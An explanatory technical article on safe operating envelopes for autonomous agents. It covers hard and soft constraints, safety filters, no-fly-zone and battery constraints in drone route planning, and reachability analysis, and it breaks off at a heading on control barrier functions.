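# Safe operating envelopes for autonomous agents: planning inside hard limits, with examples from drone delivery and network coverage

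## What an operating envelope is and where its limits enter a decision

An operating envelope is the set of states and actions within which an autonomous agent may plan and act. The agent might be a drone, a driverless car, a program that retunes a telephone network, or a language model with access to software tools. Before the agent makes any choices, its designers write down the limits of the envelope, such as which airspace to keep out of, how much battery to hold in reserve, and which commands to allow. The agent can then look for the best plan within those limits.

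The bounds can be hard or soft. A hard limit is a condition that every admissible plan must meet, however much reward the agent loses by meeting it. The agent can violate a soft limit, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Designers often intend a hard limit but build a soft one, usually because soft limits are easier to compute with.

### Plans, objectives and feasible sets

A state describes everything that affects what happens next. For a drone, this includes its position, speed, remaining charge and the time of day. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as climb or turn left, and a plan is a sequence of actions together with the states they should produce. Some agents compute a new plan for each task, while others follow a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state and is now often a trained neural network. In both cases, the planner is the part of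 the agent that searches for the best plan, whether it is a solver, a search procedure or a trained policy.

"Best" needs a measure. The designer supplies an objective J, which gives each plan a score, and a list of constraints g₁ to gₘ, which express the limits. The general problem is then:

maximise J(plan) subject to gᵢ(plan) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

Each gᵢ measures how far a plan overshoots one limit, so a negative value means the plan is within the limit. Suppose a drone must land with at least 20% of its charge. A plan that lands it with 26% passes, since g = 20 − 26 = −6, while one that lands it with 17% gives g = 3 and fails. The plans that pass every such test form the feasible set, and the planner picks the best of these. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints in machine learning, stresses that a plan outside the set is inadmissible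 however well it scores.

In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe say that constraints can limit actions or impose conditions on outcomes. A drone's commanded speed can be capped without a forecast, but planning for a minimum charge on landing requires one because wind will affect how much energy the flight uses.

### From the flight envelope to the operational design domain

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and load factors (the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight) within which it can safely fly. Engineers draw it as a region on a chart. The wings stall below a certain speed, and the structure may fail above a certain load. Flight-test crews use the term more narrowly, for the part of the design range they have already flown successfully, so their envelope grows as testing proceeds.

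At first, pilots had to keep the aircraft inside the chart themselves. Fly-by-wire controls, which put a computer between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, let software take over some of this work. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full flight envelope protection. When a pilot pulls back beyond the safe angle, the computer ignores the excess. This is close to a hard limit, although the crew can still get past it by selecting another control mode. Boeing instead gave the 777 soft limits, which pilots can exceed by using enough force on the controls.

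Critics of the Airbus approach point to a China Airlines 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive off San Francisco in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, which damaged the tail. Envelope protection would have blocked that manoeuvre. Airbus replied that its system would have kept the aircraft level. Both points are plausible. A hard limit prevents some accidents but can also block the manoeuvre needed to recover when something still goes wrong.

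Automated driving has a related concept, the operational design domain, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". One of its examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and on prescribed roads. The edge of such a domain is not always sharp. If lane markings disappear for a short stretch, the system may continue with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and ask a human to take over only if the problem lasts. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* treats the domain as unlimited at the highest level of automation.

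Regulators have built on the idea. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists reaching the domain's boundary among the conditions that a vehicle's control strategy addresses, for instance by slowing down or by performing a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In March, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described a draft of the rules that requires manufacturers to state the domain's geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. A companion regulation is still in its objection period. The United Nations (2026) will treat it as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting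 parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

An operational design domain mostly concerns circumstances that the vehicle does not control. An operating envelope also covers what the agent does in those circumstances. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues connect the two. They interpret the domain as the conditions under which a specified class of failures should never occur, and want engineers to be able to define an operating envelope in which those failures are guaranteed not to happen.

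### Three places for a limit

A limit can enter a decision as a penalty in the objective, as a restriction on the available actions before the choice, or as a check on the chosen action afterward.

Suppose a drone has two routes to a customer. The detour is worth 10 units. The shortcut is worth 13 because it saves 3 units of time and energy, but it crosses a no-fly zone. The designer subtracts a penalty of 2 for entering the zone. A penalised planner compares 10 with 13 − 2 = 11 and takes the shortcut. A constrained planner takes the detour without comparing the two values, because the shortcut is not in its feasible set. The penalised planner correctly solved the problem it was given, in which the shortcut's gain of 3 exceeded the penalty of 2.

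A larger penalty fixes this case, but the fix depends on how much the shortcut saves:

| Saving from the shortcut | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 4 | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | detour | detour | detour |
| 3 units | shortcut | detour | detour |
| 5 units | shortcut | shortcut | detour |

When a limit enters the objective as a penalty, it keeps the planner out of a forbidden zone only if the penalty exceeds the most that any violation could gain. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe driving research, gives a general condition for penalties that grow in proportion to the violation. The penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions once the penalty weight reaches the largest Lagrange multiplier. That multiplier, also called the shadow price, is how much the best achievable objective improves when a limit is relaxed by one unit. Designers seldom know it in advance.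 For smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, *CSPO* (2026) notes that an exact match typically requires an infinite weight, and that large weights can make a trained policy overcautious.

Sometimes no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The correct answer is at the limit, x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a weighted term means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the limit with room to spare but gives the worst possible score. The weighted sum is concave (it bulges upward between its ends), so its minimum is always at one end of the range, never at arcsin ε.

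Penalizing only the excess over the limit works better here. With ε = 0.5, this gives the correct answer once the weight exceeds about 1.73. But the multiplier at that answer is only about 0.58, so the threshold in *SafeRL-Kit* is unreliable for non-convex problems, and problems involving neural networks are usually non-convex.

Hard limits also help with accountability. An auditor can check a limit such as "at most 5%", and anyone who relaxes it has to change the number. Ramirez and colleagues argue that lowering the weight on a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but can pass for routine tuning. They do not object to using penalties for preferences, and a drone operator who would merely like quieter routes does not need a hard limit.

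Some methods cap expected violations instead of penalizing them. This sets a hard limit on the average but only a soft one on each flight. A policy that enters the zone once in a hundred flights satisfies a cap of 0.01 entries per flight. Oh and colleagues reject such caps for safety-critical systems because they can permit rare catastrophic failures.

**In the feasible set.** When the planner searches only among feasible plans, every plan it returns meets the limits as the designer wrote them. This holds only within the model, so a feasible plan can still end badly if the map of the zone is out of date or the battery drains faster than predicted. The feasible set may also be empty, leaving the planner with no plan to return. Even when feasible plans exist, the restricted problem can be hard to solve. Boyd and Vandenberghe answer "generally, no" to the question of whether one can solve optimisation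 problems in general. They make an exception for convex problems, for which solvers are reliable and can run in milliseconds, and cite the landing of Falcon 9 rockets as an example.

Trained models rarely have that structure. Constrained training methods can target the stated level directly by adjusting the penalty weight during training, but a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. This problem is more severe for language models. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assured Autonomy* that "prompts are not enforceable constraints, and soft penalties are not hard feasibility". They propose building limits into how a system generates plans, and argue that an agent needs more explicit constraints as it gains autonomy.

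**After the choice.** A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if it would leave the envelope. (When the agent is still learning, the filter is often called a shield.) *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes filters as the typical way to enforce hard limits on learning systems, since softer methods give assurance only on average and only once training has converged. The standard filter leaves an admissible action alone and otherwise substitutes the closest admissible one:

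minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to B(s, a) ≤ 0

Here s is the state, a is the action the agent will execute, and B is a function that is zero or negative for admissible actions.

The filter is attractive because it can work with a planner that nobody fully understands, but it does not guarantee a good plan. In the shortcut example, a filter would turn the drone aside at the edge of the zone and send it along the boundary, a route that might be worth 8 units when the detour was worth 10. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAITH* that this happens because the filter minimises the change to the present action and ignores the rest of the task. They also point out that the formula has no solution when no safe action exists. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a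 fallback for when the calculation fails.

A filter that acts last can still fail to enforce a hard limit. Zhang and colleagues train theirs as a neural network with a penalty for unsafe outputs, so they still have to choose how heavily to weight that penalty. They tested the filter on a simulated point that moves along a line with limited acceleration and earns more reward outside the safe stretch than inside it. Every run from a recoverable start stayed safe at the weight they chose, but almost none did at a quarter of that weight.

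### What a smaller envelope costs

A smaller envelope excludes more accidents and also more good plans. Tightening a limit can lower the best achievable score or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it, because every plan that remains was already available. The size of the reduction depends on which plans the limit removes. For example, a no-fly zone over an empty field that no drone needs to cross does not lower the best achievable score.

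Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping its body out of protected areas.

| Controller | Safe runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2428 |
| Filter based on a simplified model of the robot, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2094 |
| FAITH's learned filter | 99.95% | 2365 |

The strict filter lost about 14% of the return and the learned one under 3%, for the same measured safety, so most of the strict filter's loss came from forbidding safe actions. Oh and colleagues proved that if a filter steps in only when an action would leave the largest region in which the agent can stay safe forever, a policy trained to its optimum with that filter does as well as the best policy that never fails. Real filters only approximate this ideal, and an overly restrictive one can still reduce performance.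 Designers therefore aim for an envelope that excludes the dangerous plans and little else, which is difficult because they have to draw the boundary with imperfect models.

### Two applications

A delivery drone carries a parcel from a depot to an address and returns. Its state includes position, height, speed, charge and time, and its planner chooses a route and a speed. The operator wants to make many deliveries using little time and energy. The hard limits include closed airspace, minimum distances from people and buildings, space reserved for other aircraft, and enough charge to get home or to a safe landing place. Many of these limits are geometric, so a computer can test a route against them before take-off. Wind, navigation errors and other traffic make the test less certain, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

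An agent managing a mobile network can adjust the tilt and transmission power of the antennas on its masts. Tilting an antenna downward strengthens the signal near the mast and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but it may leave people at the edge of the cell without service. The operator wants fast connections and low energy use. Its main hard limit is a coverage floor, the minimum number or share of users who must receive an adequate signal. This limit applies to an outcome, which the agent can't set directly. It can set a tilt angle exactly, but can only predict how many users the new angle will leave without a signal, and may learn the true number only after making the change.

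## Writing geographic, time and battery limits so that a planner can solve them

An operator's rules for a delivery flight might require the drone to stay inside the service area, keep out of the no-fly zone, arrive before the deadline, and land back at the depot with at least 20% of its battery left. A solver needs each rule as an equation or inequality in the quantities it can set, such as the drone's position at each moment. Most of these rules translate directly, but the no-fly rule is harder because the drone can go around the zone in more than one way.

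In an invented example, a drone must fly from a depot at (0, 0) to a customer at (3, 0), with distances in kilometres. A square no-fly zone between them covers x from 1 to 2 and y from −0.5 to 0.5. The drone flies at 6 m/s. Its height is fixed, so two coordinates are enough to describe its position.

### The service area

Suppose the service area is a rectangle that runs from −0.5 to 3.5 in x and from −1.5 to 1.5 in y. Everything on one side of a straight line is a half-plane, and the rectangle is the overlap of four of them:

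x ≤ 3.5, −x ≤ 0.5, y ≤ 1.5, −y ≤ 1.5

Engineers usually write this as Ap ≤ b, where p = (x, y) is the position. Each row of the matrix A gives the direction of one side of the polygon, and the matching entry of b sets where that side lies.

The planner divides the flight into time steps and imposes these inequalities on the position at each step. It also limits the distance between consecutive positions, to 180 m for 30-second steps. All these limits are convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted points never leaves the permitted set. Fast solvers can therefore handle the problem, and a drone flying straight between two positions inside the area stays inside it. An L-shaped service area is not convex, so it needs the same treatment as a no-fly zone.

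### The no-fly zone

To be outside the square, the drone must be to the west, east, north or south of it:

x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 2 or y ≥ 0.5 or y ≤ −0.5

The "or" makes the problem non-convex. Passing north or south of the zone may be equally good, but the average of the two routes runs through it.

The big-M method turns the "or" into inequalities. It gives each side a binary variable, which must be 0 or 1, and adds a large constant M:

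x ≤ 1 + M(1 − b₁)
x ≥ 2 − M(1 − b₂)
y ≥ 0.5 − M(1 − b₃)
y ≤ −0.5 + M(1 − b₄)
b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≥ 1

If b₃ is 1, the M term is zero and the drone must be north of the zone. If b₃ is 0 and M is 10, the third line only requires y ≥ −9.5, which is true everywhere in the service area. The last line requires the drone to be on at least one side of the zone.

Each zone needs four binary variables at every time step. The outbound flight around the square takes about 540 seconds, or 18 steps, so it needs 72 binary variables. There are about 69 billion ways to pick one side per step. Solvers avoid checking them all by working on groups of cases. For each group, the solver first solves a relaxed problem in which the binary variables can be fractions. If the relaxed solution is no better than the best plan found so far, the solver discards the group.

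The big-M relaxation is weak. Setting all four variables to 0.25 turns the first inequality into x ≤ 8.5 and makes the other three just as loose, so the relaxed route goes straight through the zone. The solver then has to split the problem into many cases. *Trajectory planning with a dynamic obstacle clustering strategy using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2020) describes the computing time as prohibitive with tens of obstacles or more, and proposes grouping obstacles into clusters. Clustering reduces the number of variables but probably closes some of the legal gaps between obstacles.

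### Cutting a corner between time steps

A route can satisfy every inequality and still enter the zone. Suppose two consecutive positions are (0.94, 0.40), west of the zone, and (1.06, 0.52), north of it. Both are legal, but the straight line between them enters the zone at (1, 0.46) and leaves at (1.04, 0.50), so the drone is inside for about 10 seconds. With steps of three minutes, the drone could cross the entire zone between two legal positions.

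Shorter time steps reduce how far a path can cut into a forbidden zone between steps, but *Iterative MILP Methods for Vehicle Control Problems* warns that they also add binary variables and can increase computing time exponentially. Enlarging the zone in the model also works, but it also rules out some legal airspace.

A standard remedy (Richards and Turnbull, 2015) requires both ends of each step to lie beyond the same side of the obstacle, so that the line between them does too. In the example, the drone would need a position both west and north of the zone before it could turn the corner, which can add a time step. *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, 2025) proposes a looser rule that lets the two ends lie beyond different sides, as long as some point on the line between them lies beyond both. That point divides the line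 into two parts, each entirely beyond one of the sides.

They compared the rules in 400 simulated scenarios for a small ground vehicle, where the mathematics is the same.

| Rule | Average cost of the route | Average solving time | Longest solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends beyond the same side | 5.32 | 2.6 s | 32 s |
| One shared point on the line | 4.44 | 18.9 s | 277 s |

The planner minimizes a combination of travel time and control effort. Both rules prevent corner cutting, but the older one also excludes some safe routes. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira still consider the older rule the only suitable choice for a vehicle that replans as it moves. A drone that plans before take-off may have time to use the newer rule.

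### Chains of safe regions

Another approach is to describe where the drone can be. The free space in the example splits into four overlapping rectangles, to the west, north, east and south of the zone. The northern route passes through the west, north and east rectangles in turn. If each rectangle is a node in a graph, with links between those that overlap, the planner can choose a sequence of rectangles and a path through them at the same time. *Shortest Paths in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2021) developed the underlying mathematics, and *Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization* (Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) used it to build a motion planner.

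Their planner assigns a Bézier curve to each region. A few control points define each curve, and the curve never leaves the smallest convex shape that contains them. If the control points are in a safe region, the whole curve is too, which removes the corner-cutting problem.

Choosing the best chain is still hard in general, so the planner first solves a relaxed problem that gives each link a value between 0 and 1. It uses these values as probabilities to draw up to ten different chains at random, fits the best curve it can to each one, and keeps the curve with the lowest objective value. The relaxed problem's minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so it can be used to check the plan. If the relaxed minimum is 3.20 and the plan's value is 3.24, the plan is at most 1.25% worse than the best possible. Marcucci and colleagues usually found this gap to be very small, but they cannot guarantee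 that the method works on every problem. For example, a chain may have no curve that meets the speed limit.

They demonstrated the planner on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) only in simulation. Planning has since become much faster. In a three-dimensional quadrotor benchmark from *Accelerating Optimization over Graphs of Convex Sets via Neural Network Approximations* (2026), the original method took 28.6 seconds on the relaxed problem, while a version that uses a neural network took 0.031 seconds. FastPathPlanning, which does not use the network, took 0.069 seconds, so most of the speed-up does not depend on machine learning. An optimiser still fits the final curve inside the safe regions, so a poor guess by the network should add time or distance but not make the flight unsafe.

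*ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) adds limits on acceleration, which rule out most of the chains in its quadrotor example. The closest evidence for real flights with a load comes from a different method, *PolyFly* (2025), which also describes shapes with flat-sided solids. A quadrotor carrying a payload on a cable flew the resulting routes.

### Zones that open and close

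A delivery window requires the arrival time to be at least the earliest allowed time and at most the latest. A square no-fly zone requires the drone to be west, east, north or south of the square. If the zone is temporary, the planner has a fifth option, which is to let the drone be inside the square once it has opened to flights.

Suppose the zone opens at noon. The drone needs 167 seconds to reach its edge, so it can leave at 11:57:13, enter the zone as it opens, and arrive at 12:05:33. If the parcel is due by 12:05, the drone has to take the detour instead, which would get it there just before 12:04 if it left at 11:55.

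Safe regions can include time as an extra dimension. Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets*, stretch each region through time and cut out the space that other robots will occupy. In simulation, they coordinated up to 100 robots within a minute. Their guarantees cover speed limits but not acceleration or later smoothing of the path, so an operator who smooths a route for a real drone would need to check it against the limits again.

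### Deleting forbidden links before the search

If the drone flies only between fixed waypoints, the planner can delete every illegal link before searching for a route. In the example, the waypoints are the depot, the customer and the four corners of the square. The direct link from the depot to the customer crosses the zone, as do the links from the depot to the two far corners, so the planner deletes all three.

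The A* search algorithm can then find the shortest route through the remaining links. It repeatedly extends the path with the lowest score, which is the distance travelled plus an estimate of the distance left, here the straight-line distance to the customer. The corner at (1, 0.5) scores 1.12 + 2.06 = 3.18. The next corner, (2, 0.5), scores 2.12 + 1.12 = 3.24, and from there the drone can fly directly to the customer. A* finds the shortest route as long as its estimates are never too high. Deleting links cannot shorten the true distance, so this guarantee still holds after pruning.

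Shi and Ng (2018) applied A* to a simulated network of 77 rooftop stations in Singapore in *A Collision-Free Path Planning Algorithm for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Delivery*. They closed links during certain periods by placing imaginary drones on them, which gave those links a prohibitive waiting penalty. As with any penalty, this works only if the penalty is large enough.

Their planner fitted each new request around the existing flights and limited each flight to 20 minutes. It routed 5,000 requests for a 12-hour day in an average of 19.45 seconds. Beyond about 6,000 requests, the share it could route dropped sharply, probably because avoiding other drones made many flights too long for the battery. The limits had not changed, but the earlier flights had ruled out much of the feasible set.

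### The battery as a running budget

A simple battery limit would set a maximum distance, but a drone also uses more energy when it carries more weight. Li, Guo and Schonfeld (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Drone Logistics for Last-Mile Delivery*, estimate the energy for one leg as:

E = (e_l + e_f d) w

Here d is the distance, w is the total weight of the drone and its load, e_l covers take-off, hovering and landing, and e_f covers level flight. Their small drone weighs 3 kg and has a 300 Wh battery. It uses 0.3 Wh per kg for take-off, hovering and landing, and 10 Wh per kg for each kilometre of level flight.

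With a 1 kg parcel, the drone weighs 4 kg on the way out and 3 kg on the way back. The detour is 3.236 km each way, so the round trip uses (0.3 + 32.36) × 4 + (0.3 + 32.36) × 3 = 228.6 Wh. Keeping 20% of the charge in reserve leaves 240 Wh for the trip.

| Parcel | Straight through the zone (illegal) | Around the zone | Within the 240 Wh budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 212.1 Wh | 228.6 Wh | yes, by either route |
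| 1.5 kg | 227.3 Wh | 245.0 Wh | only by the illegal route |

The detour takes an extra 16.5 Wh, or about 8%, with the lighter parcel. The drone cannot deliver the heavier parcel, although it could if only one of the two limits applied. The zone lowers the maximum deliverable weight from 1.92 kg to 1.35 kg.

On a flight with several stops, the planner subtracts the energy for each leg from the remaining charge and lowers the weight after each delivery, so the order of the stops affects the total energy used. Li and colleagues give a simplified example with one heavy parcel and two light ones. The shortest route is 4 units long and uses 128 units of energy. Delivering the heavy parcel first lengthens the route to 4.83 units but reduces the energy used to 123.7 units. A drone with a 125-unit battery can therefore complete only the longer route.

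Planning for energy instead of distance produced modest savings in 20 of the 30 larger test problems, averaging 2.17% in those 20 and reaching at most 5.97%. It also took a lot of computation. In a separate test, the solver needed 3 seconds for 10 customers and about half an hour for 17, and it had not proved a plan optimal for 18 customers after 5,000 seconds.

### Removing impossible deliveries first

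Pruning can also make these larger problems easier to solve. Bhuiyan, Roni and Walker (2022), in *Drone Deployment Optimization for Direct Delivery with Time Windows and Battery Replacements*, delete the option of serving customer j straight after customer i if the drone would return too late to collect j's parcel. They also delete sequences with a long wait between deliveries. Those sequences break no limits, but Bhuiyan and colleagues expect the best plan to use the drone for another delivery instead. The second rule depends on the objective, so an operator with different goals might have to drop it.

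In *Reducing QUBO Complexity in Drone Delivery Through Classical Feasibility Preprocessing*, Illésová, Novák and Beseda (2026) measured the effect of such filtering. They generated possible missions of up to three stops, removed those that exceeded the payload or energy limit, and gave the rest to simulated annealing, a randomised search method.

| | Without filtering | With payload and energy filtering |
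|---|---|---|
| Average number of binary variables | 170.25 | 119.86 (29.6% fewer) |
| Runs that returned a feasible plan | 66.25% | 100% |

Filtering also removed 49.2% of the interactions between variables and cut the average search time by 31.26%, excluding the time spent generating and checking missions. The best plan was still available in every test, as expected of a filter that removes only missions no valid plan could use.

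The improvement in feasibility is not very surprising, because the unfiltered version had no payload or energy limits in its formula, so nothing discouraged the search from choosing an overloaded drone. It is unclear how much filtering would help an ordinary mixed-integer solver, which already took a median of only 0.01 seconds in the scaling test, compared with 9.1 seconds for annealing. The test problems were also synthetic and did not include no-fly zones.

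### A customer inside the zone

If the customer is instead at (1.5, 0), in the middle of the square, the drone must be at that point at delivery, but the point is not west, east, north or south of the zone. No plan exists, however large the battery. A mixed-integer solver reports that the problem is infeasible, while A* runs out of links to try.

The model of Li and colleagues requires a drone to visit every customer exactly once, so if a single customer is unreachable, no schedule is feasible for the entire fleet. An operator can avoid this by checking separately whether a drone can reach each address before planning the day's routes. It could then offer an unreachable customer a collection point outside the zone, or send the parcel by road.

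### How many customers the limits exclude

Bhuiyan and colleagues studied the loss of reach using an hour of food-delivery data for 126 customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. They measured a six-rotor drone's power use in real flights and calculated which customers it could serve while keeping a 15% battery reserve. They then compared straight flights with flights that followed roads to avoid places such as schools, large buildings and private property.

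| Speed | Parcel | Out of range, straight flight | Out of range, following roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.41 m/s | 1.13 kg | 0 | 15 |
| 13.41 m/s | 2.27 kg | 0 | 23 |
| 13.41 m/s | 4.54 kg | 10 | 37 |
| 6.71 m/s | 1.13 kg | 27 | 49 |
| 6.71 m/s | 2.27 kg | 29 | 57 |
| 6.71 m/s | 4.54 kg | 45 | 82 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0 instead of 10 for straight flights with the heaviest parcel at the higher speed.)

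In the worst case, 82 of the 126 customers were out of range. Of these, 45 were out of range even in a straight line, and the other 37 were out of range because the drone had to follow roads. The slower drone drew less power but stayed in the air much longer, so it used more energy per delivery. A low speed limit set as a precaution can therefore put as many customers out of range as a restriction on routes.

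Even for the 44 customers that the drone could reach in every setting, following roads increased energy use by 72% at the higher speed with the lightest parcel. The fleet also needed 22% more drones and three times as many battery replacements.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the no-fly zones themselves. Bhuiyan and colleagues used the road network as a simple way to avoid the zones instead of mapping them. A drone that follows roads cannot use the legal airspace between them, and the model also has it hover for 7 seconds at each turn. A planner that encoded each zone separately could use that airspace, but would need accurate maps and more computing time.

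## Limits that depend on motion: staying where recovery is still possible

The fences and no-fly zones in the previous section restrict where a drone may be, but whether it can obey them also depends on how fast it is moving. A drone that brakes at a = 4 m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from a speed of v, so at 20 m/s it needs 50 m. If it is 30 m from a fence and flying straight at it at that speed, it has not broken any rule yet, but it cannot avoid crossing the fence. Turning does not help, because with 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, its tightest turn at 20 m/s has a radius of 100 m.

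Any delay before the brakes act adds to the distance:

| Speed toward the fence | Stopping distance | With a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 4.5 m | 10.5 m |
| 12 m/s | 18 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 70 m |

The same formula gives a speed limit of √(2ad) at each distance d from the fence. At 18 m, the drone may fly toward the fence at no more than 12 m/s, or about 8.6 m/s when the delay is included.

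An operator could instead cap the speed at 20 m/s and move the fence in by 50 m. That limit is easy to plan with, but it would close almost 6% of the airspace in the earlier example's 4 km by 3 km service area, even to drones flying slowly enough to stop in time. A limit on distance and speed together keeps that strip open to those drones.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set, which mathematicians call the viability kernel, contains the states from which the agent can still stay within its limits forever. For the drone, these are the states with d ≥ v²/(2a) when it is moving toward the fence, and d ≥ 0 when it is not. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same set for a robot approaching a wall. States inside the fence but outside this set are called "inevitable collision states".

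In every state in the recoverable set, the agent has an action that keeps it in the set. Some smaller sets also have this property, such as the set of states where a drone is hovering inside the fence, since it can keep hovering. An agent confined to a smaller set like this is safe, but it cannot make some useful flights that the full recoverable set would allow.

Once the state includes the battery charge, a drone can't stay safe for ever by hovering, because it will eventually run out of power and fall. The safe set must then depend on where the drone can land.

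### Pruning states with no safe action

When there are finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the recoverable set by repeatedly deleting states. It starts with every state that satisfies the limits and deletes those in which every action breaks a limit at the next step. Some of the remaining states may now lead only to deleted ones, so it deletes those too, and repeats this until there are none left to delete.

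Suppose the drone chooses once a second between braking at 4 m/s², holding its speed and accelerating at 4 m/s². Its speeds are multiples of 4 m/s. This table gives the shortest distance from the fence that survives each round:

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 8 m/s | 6 m | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| 12 m/s | 10 m | 16 m | 18 m | 18 m | 18 m |
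| 16 m/s | 14 m | 24 m | 30 m | 32 m | 32 m |
| 20 m/s | 18 m | 32 m | 42 m | 48 m | 50 m |

The first round covers only one second, so it accepts a drone flying at 20 m/s that is 18 m from the fence. By the fifth round, the distances exactly match the stopping distance, v²/(2a). A filter that checks only the next step would therefore let the drone into states where it can no longer stop before the fence.

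*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies this pruning to a simulated aircraft that flies at several times the speed of sound. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle (how steeply the aircraft climbs or descends) and mass. The agent chooses among 20 actions, each pairing one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings.

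The hard limits restrict air pressure on the vehicle, load factor, and heating, and require a speed between Mach 4 and Mach 15. A soft limit, the "safety box", covers altitudes within 8 km of the 35 km cruising altitude, speeds within 800 m/s of the 2,500 m/s cruising speed, and flight angles within 5° of level.

Rastgoftar divides the state space into about 10,000 cells and removes those from which no sequence of actions can keep meeting the hard limits. The agent then learns by trial and error, using a table that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each cell. An action mask removes forbidden actions before each choice, leaving only those that lead to a remaining cell. The learning rule also ignores forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next cell, because otherwise the agent could overrate a cell based on an action with a high estimated reward that it cannot take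 there.

In the paper's simulated flight, the aircraft starts with a flight-path angle outside the box, returns to the box and stays there without breaking a hard limit. This is weak evidence for the benefit of pruning, because Rastgoftar does not compare the agent with one that checks only the next step, or report how many cells the pruning removed. The calculation also tests each cell at only one representative state, so an action that is safe there might be unsafe elsewhere in the cell. The training procedure includes a reset for flights that break a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee for the cells fully applied to the continuous model.

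### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Pruning sorts states into recoverable and unrecoverable. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, also measures how much room is left. It computes a value V for each state x, which is the smallest distance from the fence that the drone will ever reach if it acts as well as possible from then on:

V(x) = max over future actions of the minimum over future times of c

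Here c is the current distance from the fence, negative outside it. The recoverable set contains the states where V ≥ 0. For a drone at distance d moving toward the fence at speed v, with braking deceleration a, V = d − v²/(2a). At 60 m and 20 m/s, a drone that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop 10 m before the fence.

For more complicated vehicles, a computer calculates V on a grid. It first sets V equal to c everywhere, then works backward in short time steps Δt:

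V_new(x) = min { c(x), V(x) + Δt · max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) }

The function f gives the rate at which the state changes under action u, so the second term is the best value the drone can have a moment later. We take the minimum with c because the worst future distance can't be greater than the present one. The computer repeats the step until the values settle.

The method can also allow for disturbances. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat them as the moves of an opponent that responds to each action with the worst disturbance within a stated bound. If a tailwind could reduce the drone's effective braking to 3 m/s², for example, its stopping distance from 20 m/s would rise to about 67 m. This calculation assumes the worst case, so the limits can be less cautious when disturbances are random and their probabilities are known.

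The main drawback is how quickly the computation grows with the number of state variables. With M grid points for each of n variables, the grid has Mⁿ points, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains. At 100 points per variable, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points, and one for a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions has a trillion. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, described problems with about five variables as intractable. Derajić now puts the practical limit at roughly five or six. Faster computers have not raised this limit much, because each extra variable multiplies the work by M.

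When parts of a system move independently, the problem can be split into smaller ones, and Chen and Tomlin showed how to reconstruct the exact solution from them. If a drone's three axes were independent, three grids of 10,000 points could replace the grid of a trillion. A real quadrotor's axes are not independent, but Bansal and colleagues describe a later method that allows the parts to share some states and controls. It has handled quadrotor models with six and ten variables.

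Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, and Derajić trained them for models with up to 13 variables. However, a small error near the boundary can label an unrecoverable state as safe. To limit such errors, the network learns only how much to subtract from the distance c, and this amount is never negative. No error can then place a known obstacle inside the predicted safe set, but the network can still underestimate the stopping distance.

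A solution is also valid only for the obstacles included in the calculation. This matters less for a delivery drone with a published fence than for a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves.

### Control barrier functions

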